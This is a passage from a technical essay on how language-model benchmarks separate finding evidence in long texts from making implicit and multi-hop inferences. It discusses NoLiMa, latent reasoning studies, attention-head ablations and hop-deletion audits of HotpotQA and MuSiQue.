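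A shared word can also lower a model's score. Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence that repeats the question's keyword, much as a book might mention a newspaper article about Dresden. GPT-4o's effective length, the longest text at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score, fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The extra sentence hardly lengthens the text and leaves the required inference unchanged, so it must have drawn the model away from the needle.

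### Finding the needle or making the inference?

Llama seems able to do each half of the task. It connects the needle with the question in short texts, and it finds the needle in long ones when the question repeats the needle's words. If the two abilities were independent, its accuracy on the standard questions at 32,000 tokens would be about 0.985 × 0.973, or 96%, but it is 42.7%. The drop therefore reflects trouble finding the needle more than an inability to make the inference. To find the needle, the model has to use the unstated link, because the question gives no other clue.

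However, a good score on short texts doesn't show that the model makes the link reliably. Suppose that each irrelevant sentence has the same small chance r of seeming a better answer than the needle. With n irrelevant sentences,

accuracy = (1 − r)^n

At twenty tokens per sentence, a text of 32,000 tokens has about 1,600 sentences. Llama's accuracy implies that one sentence in 2,800 outranks the needle on one-hop questions, one in 1,200 on two-hop questions, and one in 106,000 on direct questions. In a text of 25 sentences, the same error rates would give 99% accuracy on one-hop questions and 98% on two-hop questions. A slightly unreliable link can therefore look nearly perfect on a single page but fail in a long text. Real errors are less uniform, since some needles are harder than others, but the calculation shows why finding and inferring are hard to separate.

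Banerjee and colleagues tested the search separately, using a few of NoLiMa's diet needles. They split a haystack of a million characters into 5,671 lines and ranked the lines with three systems. For two-hop questions, they added a second needle that stated the missing link, such as that Brandade contains fish, and the systems had to find both needles. The table shows how many top-ranked lines one would have to keep to include every needle.

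| System | One-hop | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Dense retriever | 104 | 920 |
| Reranker | 1 | 149 |

The reranker, a model with eight billion parameters, ranked the one-hop needle first at every text length, so even a fairly small model can detect the connection when given the question and needle together. The two-hop questions were harder for all three systems, partly because the search had to find two sentences. BM25 came last, as expected without shared words. Its exact ranks mean less because all lines that share no word with the question score zero, and their order depends on how the program breaks ties.

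Banerjee and colleagues also gave four language models the same retrieved lines in two orders, one of them set by a reranker. Accuracy was higher with the reranker's order in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in two. Each comparison had only eight questions, but the lines and the required inference were the same, so the gains came from the position of the evidence in the text.

### Does length itself harm inference?

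Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, provide the main evidence that difficulty finding the facts does not fully explain models' errors on long texts. They added padding between the facts and the question in short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

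Accuracy also fell when the padding was only spaces, including when the spaces came first and the facts were right next to the question. In another version, Du and colleagues blocked the models from attending to the padding, so the models processed the same words as in the short problem, only further apart. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama and Mistral 7B still lost 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the task.

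Larger commercial models' scores fell less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score didn't fall on the task of adding up variables, and it fell by 7 points on school mathematics problems. On NoLiMa, its score fell by almost 30 points at a similar length. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but length alone probably explains only a small part of GPT-4o's decline on NoLiMa.

The figures for Claude are less reliable. The published table gives identical results for adding variables and for writing code, which looks like a copying error. It also implies that Claude's accuracy on four-option questions fell to 14.6%. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the responses may have included refusals or answers in the wrong format.

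Du and colleagues did not test Llama 3.3 70B, the model in NoLiMa's ablations. Its 98.5% on direct questions shows that it can find and copy a name from a long text, but a direct question requires no inference, so the score can't rule out that length harms inference too. A better check would be to leave the haystack at 32,000 tokens and repeat the needle just before the question. A return to about 97% accuracy would mean that the difficulty was in finding the needle, while continued low accuracy would mean that length was affecting the inference.

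Du and colleagues also tried a remedy: they had the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that recitation alone. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of padding, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. This would help less on NoLiMa, because a model has to find the needle before it can recite it.

### Newer models on the same needles

Banerjee and colleagues also gave newer models the haystacks directly, at lengths from 10,000 to a million characters (very roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens). These are some of the results, in percent, when the models gave only an answer. The longest text was 700,000 characters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a million for the others.

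| Model | One-hop, shortest | One-hop, longest | Two-hop, shortest | Two-hop, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 56.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 |

GPT-5's scores barely decline with length, but those of Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.2 still do. Each score is based on only 16 cases, so one case changes it by more than six points. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5's release in August 2025.

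The improvement since early 2025 is also smaller than it looks, because these needles are easier than NoLiMa as a whole. On these needles, GPT-4o scored 93.8% on one-hop questions and 87.5% on two-hop questions in texts of about 50,000 tokens (200,000 characters). On the full NoLiMa set, it had scored 69.7% in shorter texts of 32,000 tokens.

Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5.2 missed about a third of the two-hop questions even in the shortest text. Difficulty finding the relevant text is unlikely to explain this, since both models answered every one-hop question correctly at that length. They may not have known what Brandade contains, or may not have used that fact without writing out their reasoning. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for a short chain of reasoning, with citations required in both conditions, two-hop accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points and one-hop accuracy by 2.2.

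Those gains could come from better inference or from a better search. A model that writes "Brandade contains fish, so I need someone who avoids fish" has produced words closer to "vegan" than those in the question, much like rewriting a query for BM25. Reasoning did not remove the difficulty in the original study, though. On NoLiMa's ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was nearly perfect on short texts but scored 31.1% at 32,000 tokens.

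Language models can combine two facts across a long text when the text states both. Banerjee and colleagues built another test that places both facts, for example about a company and its product, among unrelated sentences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters, and Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 93% up to 700,000. But on the NoLiMa needles, Sonnet's two-hop accuracy was between 37.5% and 68.8% in texts of 200,000 characters or more.

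In one variant, the stated link contradicts general knowledge. For example, the text might state that black coffee contains milk, and the model is asked who cannot drink black coffee. Average accuracy across the models fell from 76.2% with true links to 69.2% with false ones. General knowledge about coffee alone would not lead a model to the lactose-intolerant character, so most of the correct answers seem to use the text. But that character may be the only one in the book with a dietary restriction, in which case a model could choose the right name from the words "cannot drink" without using the sentence about milk.

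### A hard search with a simple check

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) uses tasks in which the search is difficult but each decision is simple. In one task, a model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and has to find five consecutive ones in alphabetical order. The question gives no word to look for, and answering it requires no general knowledge.

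Jain and Velingker then added eight decoys, each a run of five strings with one neighbouring pair out of order. They scattered the decoys through the list in one version and grouped them near the correct run in another. The models in the table used their high reasoning setting.

| Model | No decoys | Scattered decoys | Grouped decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
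| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Both versions have the same number of decoys and require the same comparison of letters, so the difference comes from the layout. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted runs stands out from the rest of the list, which gives the model a shortcut for finding where to look. That would explain why scores were higher with grouped decoys than with no decoys.

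The number of items to search also matters separately from the length in tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 items into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. (It scored 92% instead of 62% on the original list because they allowed it a longer output.)

They also checked whether models found the right run but copied it badly. None of the wrong answers began with the correct first word, so the models were looking in the wrong place. In many other failures, the model reached its output limit before it finished. A low score on a long-text benchmark can therefore mean that the search was too long for the model's output limit, even if every step was easy.

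Random strings probably exaggerate the effect of decoys. On word lists from real documents, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%. Grouping the decoys still raised their scores to 93% and 68%, respectively.

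## Is linking a landmark to its country reasoning or recall?

Suppose a model is told that Lenna was at Big Ben and answers that she was in the UK. On a broad view, this is inference because any step from a stated fact to an unstated one counts as inference. On a narrower view, the model has a stored association between Big Ben and the UK, which appeared together thousands of times in its training data, and it reasons only if it combines that association with something new, such as the fact that Lenna was there.

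The broad view fits ordinary usage, since we say people infer where Lenna was even though most of them already know where Big Ben is. But on the narrow view, a model that relies on stored associations will do well on famous landmarks and badly on places it has rarely encountered, which matters to anyone who uses the score. Zimmerman and colleagues see no sharp line between reasoning and recall, because almost everything a language model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. They think it is more useful to ask which kinds of pattern a model uses. One way to find out is to compare items that differ in how much of the answer a model could have stored.

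### Four items

| Item | What the text supplies | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lenna was at Big Ben | Where Lenna was | The country of a very famous landmark |
| Omar was at a small village museum | Where Omar was | The country of a place it has rarely met |
| Priya was at the Orrivale Tower, an invented landmark that the text places in Uruguay | Where Priya was, and the tower's country | Nothing about the tower |
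| On 13 October, Maeve writes that she visited the Smithsonian "seven days ago" | The date of the message and the interval | Subtraction and the calendar |

All four are inference on the broad view. On the narrow view, the Big Ben item is doubtful, because the stored link between Big Ben and the UK may be enough to solve it. Given a question about the UK, a retriever only has to return the message that its training associates most strongly with the UK, and doesn't have to conclude anything about Lenna.

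The museum item requires rarer knowledge than the Big Ben item but no more inference. ImpliRet tends toward items that need rarer knowledge, since it excludes landmarks that the retriever Contriever placed close to their countries. This filter makes the items harder, but mainly as a test of recall.

The Orrivale Tower is invented, so no model can recall which country it is in. However, its name appears in both the statement about Priya and the statement about Uruguay, so entity matching is again enough to connect them.

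The date item comes closest to having no stored answer, but a model could still have memorised parts of it. The subtraction 13 − 7 = 6 appears in any language model's training data. ImpliRet's forum posts use intervals of two to seven days in a single year, which gives 366 × 6 = 2,196 combinations of date and interval, few enough for a large model to memorise. But the model can't have memorised that this interval goes with the date of Maeve's message.

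### Knowing the facts and combining them

Katz, Geva and Berant (2022) made an early attempt to separate the steps of implicit inference in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models*. They collected 615 questions, such as whether Linnaeus edited Darwin's draft of *Origin of Species*, and asked GPT-3 which unstated relations each one required. In this example, the relations are the year Linnaeus died and the year the book was published, which must then be looked up and compared to answer the question. The largest model recovered 53% to 59% of the relations, depending on the source of the questions. It recovered 19% to 33% when it saw only the main terms, such as "Linnaeus" and "Origin of Species", so it was using the whole question and not just guessing from the names.

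Yet GPT-3 answered the questions no more accurately when it was given the correct relations, so working out which fact was needed was not the main obstacle. Katz and colleagues, who ran the test, suggest that the difficulty was in retrieving the facts and reasoning over them.

More recently, researchers have studied how often a model can combine two facts it knows without writing out any steps, which they call latent reasoning. This matters for retrieval because a dense retriever cannot write out "Big Ben is in the UK, so Lenna was in the UK".

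In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SOCRATES to test whether models can combine facts internally without relying on shortcuts. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and a model could give the right answer without using the year. The dataset therefore excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. It also excludes questions that models could answer by guessing or from a partial match.

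Their measure, latent composability, counts only the questions for which the model knows both single facts:

latent composability = (both facts and the two-hop answer right) / (both facts right)

Composability is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly, counting only those for which it knows both facts. The best models reached 80% when the intermediate entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model knows both facts for every question counted.

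Landmark items require a model to identify the country a place is in, while date items require it to identify a day from a message. The SOCRATES results suggest that models may be much better at using an unstated country than an unstated date. If so, an average over landmarks and dates, like the one ImpliRet reports, could combine two largely unrelated abilities.

The comparison isn't exact, because the years in SOCRATES are facts that a model recalls, such as a year of birth, while a model must calculate 6 October from the text. The 5% therefore doesn't measure date arithmetic. The figure for countries may also be somewhat too high, because a person's name often hints at their country but hardly ever at their exact year of birth, though removing guessable questions should have reduced this problem. Where a company keeps its training data secret, nobody outside can be sure that two entities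 never appeared together in it.

### Why a model can know both facts and still fail

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial symbols, so they knew what was in its training data. The model learned a large set of single facts. For some of them, it also saw two-hop questions that chained one fact to another. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on chains it had not seen.

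The model eventually answered new chains perfectly when both facts had appeared in other chains during training. Later in training, it also improved on chains where only the second fact had appeared in other chains. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model had learned the fact.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to how the model's eight layers divided the task. The model had identified the intermediate entity by the fifth layer. But for single facts, the lower layers retrieved the answer and the upper layers only turned it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up a second fact unless training included chains that required it. When Zhang and colleagues redesigned the model to pass information through the same layers twice, the lower layers could look up the second fact too, and the model succeeded on every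 kind of chain.

If large language models work similarly, a model might name the obscure museum's country when asked directly and still be unable to use it in a chain. Testing the required knowledge separately, as Bean and colleagues advise, would then not fully distinguish ignorance from failed inference. Practice in chains might also explain the gap in SOCRATES, since writers often use a country as an intermediate step, as in "the capital of her home country", and seldom use a year that way. This is a guess, because artificial symbols are very different from ordinary text.

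Testing models on invented facts is another way to rule out memorised answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned separately, but they could succeed when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one was invented and the other real. The Big Ben item also pairs an invented fact, Lenna's visit, with a real one, Big Ben's location. The models' successes with this kind of pair are good evidence that a model can combine a stored fact with a new one, although it may not do so on every landmark item it gets right.

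### Longer chains in newer models

Recent models are much better at combining facts learned in training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its steps (a chain of thought, or "CoT").

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
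|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Lack of knowledge does not explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and with written reasoning it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly.

Greenblatt chose largely unrelated facts and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also tried to avoid links that are too familiar. For example, texts so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president that the phrase is practically another name for him, and a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two. The same may be true of "Big Ben" and its link to London and the UK. The number of hops in a question then depends partly on a model's training data, so a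 question that makes one model combine facts can test only recall in another.

The Gemini and Opus 4 scores in the table come from prompts that added a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. The count contains no information about the question, so it probably helps by giving the model more room to compute. This is some evidence that the model does more than retrieve a stored answer. However, Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround. He estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the results.

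In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Subramani compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, many of them made up for the test. Four of the prompts involve a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. They all ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, but they differ in how they identify the capital.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
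|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known, which suggests that it was following at least part of the chain. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could skip the rivers and guess from the end of the question, but then the start of the question should have made little difference. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some facts are rare, compared with two or three for Sol, but describes the test as unsystematic.

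Subramani suspects that Astra improved because of a looped design, which runs information through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues built a small model with this design, and Subramani's explanation would fit their results, but Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours.

#### When the text states every fact

In the Orrivale Tower item, the text supplies both facts, and models have to connect them without help from memory. Small models can fail even at this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the text gives the birth years of three people and links each of three more people to one of the first three, born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Models with up to eight billion parameters,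 trained on up to a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that.

Larger models can follow such chains. Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions, when Greenblatt gave it tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the problem. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, 2026).

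Greenblatt notes that a model can solve the version with tables by matching exact strings at each hop. The model still has to make the matches in the right order and carry each result forward, which meets the narrow view's requirement for a new combination. But a perfect score doesn't show whether the model could have supplied a missing fact, as the landmark items require.

### Switching off parts of a model

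Another approach is to disable parts of a model and see which abilities disappear. These parts can be attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Earlier methods identified heads that copy words from the text into the answer. Those methods don't work for an item like NoLiMa's opera house, where a head has to use the mention of a landmark to help produce the name "Yuki".

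Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score heads by what they write as well as where they look. For each position in the text,

contribution = a × (w · u)

where a is how strongly the head attends to that position, w is what it would write from there, and u is the direction that makes the right name more likely as the next word. A head's score is the total contribution from the needle minus the contribution from an equally long stretch of other text. In their illustrative example, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 altogether, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5.

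Gema and colleagues scored the heads on NoLiMa's one-hop items in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then ran 800 other items with the highest-scoring heads disabled. They disabled each head by replacing its query vector, which determines what the head attends to, with an average, so that the question could no longer guide the head's attention.

With all its attention heads active, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. When Gema and colleagues disabled 50 of its 1,152 heads, it scored 0.000. Four of the other five models also fell close to zero, and the fifth, Qwen3-32B, fell to about 0.1. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by an older, copying-based method left the score at 0.292, and disabling random heads had little effect.

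Gema and colleagues chose the heads for pushing the model towards the right name, and disabling any such heads might lower the score. They therefore also disabled heads that push towards the right name mainly from text outside the needle. Scores stayed near their original level, so it matters which text the heads draw on.

The heads don't seem to store facts about places. With them disabled, the models still matched cities to countries, answered popular trivia questions and did simple sums about as well as before. This counts against the idea that a NoLiMa score measures only geographical knowledge, because a model can lose the ability to name the right character while still recalling geographical facts. But the control tested cities rather than landmarks, so a closer check would be to ask the altered model where the Semper Opera House is.

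The results don't show that the heads perform inference, either. Disabling them also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though less steeply, so some of the heads help find and copy stated information. On two tests that require combining facts from a text, disabling the heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20. In the Gemma and OLMo models, though, disabling heads chosen by the copying-based method instead lowered accuracy more on one of these tests.

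A causal test of this kind can show that a model needs certain heads for a task, but not what kind of process those heads are part of. Earlier layers may already have added "Dresden" to the model's internal representation of "Semper Opera House" before a head processes the name. The head would then only have to match Dresden in the question with Dresden in the needle. That would be a stored association followed by a match, which is inference on the broad view but may not be on the narrow one.

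A more specific test would replace the model's representation of the Semper Opera House with that of the Sydney Opera House, instead of disabling the heads, and leave the wording of the needle unchanged. If the model stopped naming Yuki as the character who has been to Dresden, and named her when asked who has been to Sydney, its answers would depend on where it locates the building. A loose association between Dresden and opera could not produce both changes.

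## Do multi-hop questions need every hop?

Researchers can also leave the model intact and remove evidence from the text. If a text states both hops of a two-hop question, a model that needs both should fail when either one is removed. This test works on commercial models too, because it doesn't require access to their internals.

Many of these tests use HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers wrote each question to require facts from two articles. In the usual version, a model receives ten paragraphs. Two are gold paragraphs, which contain the evidence, and eight are distractors that share words with the question. About four fifths of the questions are bridge questions, in which one gold paragraph supplies a name that leads to the other. The rest are comparisons, such as which of two people was born first.

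### Answering with part of the input missing

A partial-input baseline is a system tested without some of the information the task is supposed to require. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built one by training BERT, an early language model, to read each HotpotQA paragraph separately and keep the answer from the most promising one. The model couldn't combine two paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 F1, close to the 69.8 of the best published system. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer and penalises both extra and missing words. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the name without knowing anything about the reserve.

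People could also answer many multi-hop questions without every hop. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on bridge questions when given all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 with one gold paragraph withheld. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions and judged that only 27 required both hops. In 35 of the others, the distractors were too weak to make both hops necessary, mostly because only one paragraph described the kind of thing the question asked about.

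In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately from the others. For 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, it picked a sentence that contained the answer, compared with 5.4% for picking at random. One question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi already contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". On WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset, a model that was given none of the passages chose the right option 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that used the passages scored from 56.0% to 64.8%.

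If a baseline given only part of the input scores well above chance, a shortcut must exist, because the baseline can't have used the missing part. A low score is much weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, since the baseline may be too weak or have the wrong training. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with paragraphs that their single-paragraph model rated likely to contain the answer, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. But when they retrained the model on the new distractors, it recovered to 60.1, still without combining paragraphs.

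A successful baseline also does not show whether other models take the same shortcut. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this that works on any model. The model answers the question twice, each time with a different gold paragraph missing, and the test keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is right, the model can succeed without connecting the two paragraphs, which Trivedi and colleagues call disconnected reasoning (DiRe). XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points required more than disconnected reasoning. A much simpler model scored about as many points of that kind, so most of XLNet's lead over it came from disconnected reasoning.

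The same researchers then built a dataset to resist these shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) explains the incentive to skip hops with a small calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, so that it follows a chain of k steps correctly with probability p^k. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier results with probability r, however long the chain is. With p = 0.9 and four steps, following the chain succeeds 66% of the time, so a model with r = 0.7 does better by skipping to the last step.

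MuSiQue joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" MuSiQue hid the linking name in each later question, here Sam Nujoma, and rejected the question if a trained model could still answer it. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed this filter. A model that reads each paragraph separately scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. But the filter is itself a partial-input baseline, so it can't rule out shortcuts that a stronger model would find.

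### Adding a false trail

Another method keeps the evidence and adds a wrong answer that a shortcut could lead to. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) use a question that asks where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. Jiang and Bansal add a copy of the Tata paragraph in which the company has another name and Delhi replaces Mumbai. The right answer is unchanged, but a search for "headquartered" now leads to two cities. On questions altered this way, a standard model's share of exactly right answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%.

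Five years later, these documents no longer lowered language models' scores. Llama 2 70B scored 53.9 F1 without them and 54.6 with them, according to Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They warn that the absence of a drop doesn't prove that a model can reason over several hops, since the test may be unsuitable. They therefore wrote false paragraphs that together lead to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One false paragraph puts the team's playoff games in an invented arena, and another gives that arena 4,500 seats. GPT-3.5's score fell from 77.2 to 52.7 when such paragraphs were added, and GPT-4's fell by 14 points with four of them.

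A drop in score is ambiguous too. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more when the false paragraphs did not connect with each other (25.2 points, against 23.8 when they did), so similar-looking text was enough to mislead it. Even a model that tries to follow both hops may confuse "playoff" with "home". False trails show what a model mixes up, but they don't directly measure whether it needs each hop.

### Deleting one hop at a time

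Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measure this need with the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). They first give a model the full text and keep only the questions that it answers correctly. Then they delete the evidence for one hop, ask the same question again, restore the evidence and move on to the next hop. For n questions answered correctly at first,

BNR = (1/n) × sum over the n questions of (deletions that make the answer wrong / deletions tried)

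Here is an example with three questions.

| Question | Deletions tried | Deletions that make the answer wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The BNR is (1.00 + 0.33 + 0.00) / 3 = 0.44. Averaging by question keeps long chains from counting more than short ones. Questions that the model gets wrong with the full text are excluded, so a BNR is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. For example, a model that answers only one question in a hundred correctly, and gets that question wrong after every deletion, has a BNR of 100%.

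Tao and colleagues audited five datasets with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other four. Two of the datasets, FalseCoTQA and the set by Bhuiya and colleagues, are adversarial. FalseCoTQA adds false chains to MuSiQue questions. The table shows percentages averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
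|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The background column is a control. Any deletion might lower accuracy by breaking up the text, so Tao and colleagues also deleted irrelevant text of about the same length as the evidence. Accuracy hardly changed, except for a four-point fall on FalseCoTQA, so the larger losses come from the missing evidence.

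*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) says that its dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, "ensures multi-hop reasoning". Yet the three models in the audit kept the right answer after an average of 83% of deletions.

### What does a low BNR mean?

A shortcut that skips the first hop can't be the whole explanation. A model using it would still need the evidence that contains the answer, so on a two-hop question it should fail after one of the two deletions, giving a BNR of 50%. On MuSiQue, which has longer chains, the BNR would be about 41%. The measured rates are far lower. Even if every lost answer on HotpotQA came from deleting the final hop, that deletion would have made the models fail only 33% of the time. In the other two thirds of cases, they would have recovered the answer without the sentences meant to contain it.

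Some of these recoveries are probably guesses, since many comparison questions have only two possible answers. Others may come from duplicate evidence. Tao and colleagues deleted only the supporting sentences in HotpotQA, and the rest of the paragraph may repeat or imply the same fact. They found signs of the same problem in LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents, when they deleted a random fifth of the text in each of three separate trials. If each answer depended on a single place in the document, 51% of answers would survive all three deletions (0.8³), or 61% if models also guessed among the four options. The observed share was 75% to 82%.

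The models may also know the facts already. One MuSiQue question asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. The chain runs from Giles to Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. A model that knows Belfast is in Northern Ireland doesn't need the second paragraph. It can combine what the text states about Giles with general knowledge about Belfast, which is the kind of inference the Big Ben item requires. A low BNR can therefore indicate either implicit inference or its absence. Similarly, Trivedi and colleagues concede that DiRe unfairly penalises a model that connects the facts properly but already knows some of them.

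Deleting one paragraph at a time doesn't show whether the model used general knowledge of where Belfast is or had memorised the answer to the question about Giles. Asking the question with no text would reveal a memorised answer, and asking separately where Belfast is would reveal that knowledge.

An answer given after a deletion also doesn't show how the model reached its answer before. Models were told to give only an answer, so a model that had followed every hop in the full text might answer from memory once a paragraph was missing. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR doesn't show whether a model used a hop internally.

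### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rewrote the 790 MuSiQue questions so that models would need every hop. Their example involves a manuscript by a man's son and the museum that displays it.

They first replace the people, works and places in the question and its evidence with invented ones, so that no model can answer from memory. The man becomes Evan Hale, his son wrote *Winter Letters*, and Harbor Museum displays it. Next, they split some facts into two premises. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7. Finally, they add complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum, so a model that looks only for a manuscript in a museum finds two. They insert the new sentences into the original passages, which they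 otherwise leave unchanged.

Software and language models checked the items and removed faulty ones before the deletion tests began. Tao and colleagues did not choose questions based on the test results. Two people also reviewed a sample of 100, with a third settling disagreements, and they accepted 98.

Average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full text fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%, depending on the model. BNR also rose by 67 to 70 points on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so the rise isn't just due to a change in which questions the models answered correctly. Deleting background text left about 90% or more of the correct answers intact, while deleting a hop left about 6%.

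Tao and colleagues tested the steps separately on 73 questions to find out which change mattered most. They used two kinds of false path. A strict path departs from the question's requirements only at the hop under test, as the nephew's does, while a flexible path may depart at a later hop. The table gives averages in percent. The older models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

| Version | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, current models |
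|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible false paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict false paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
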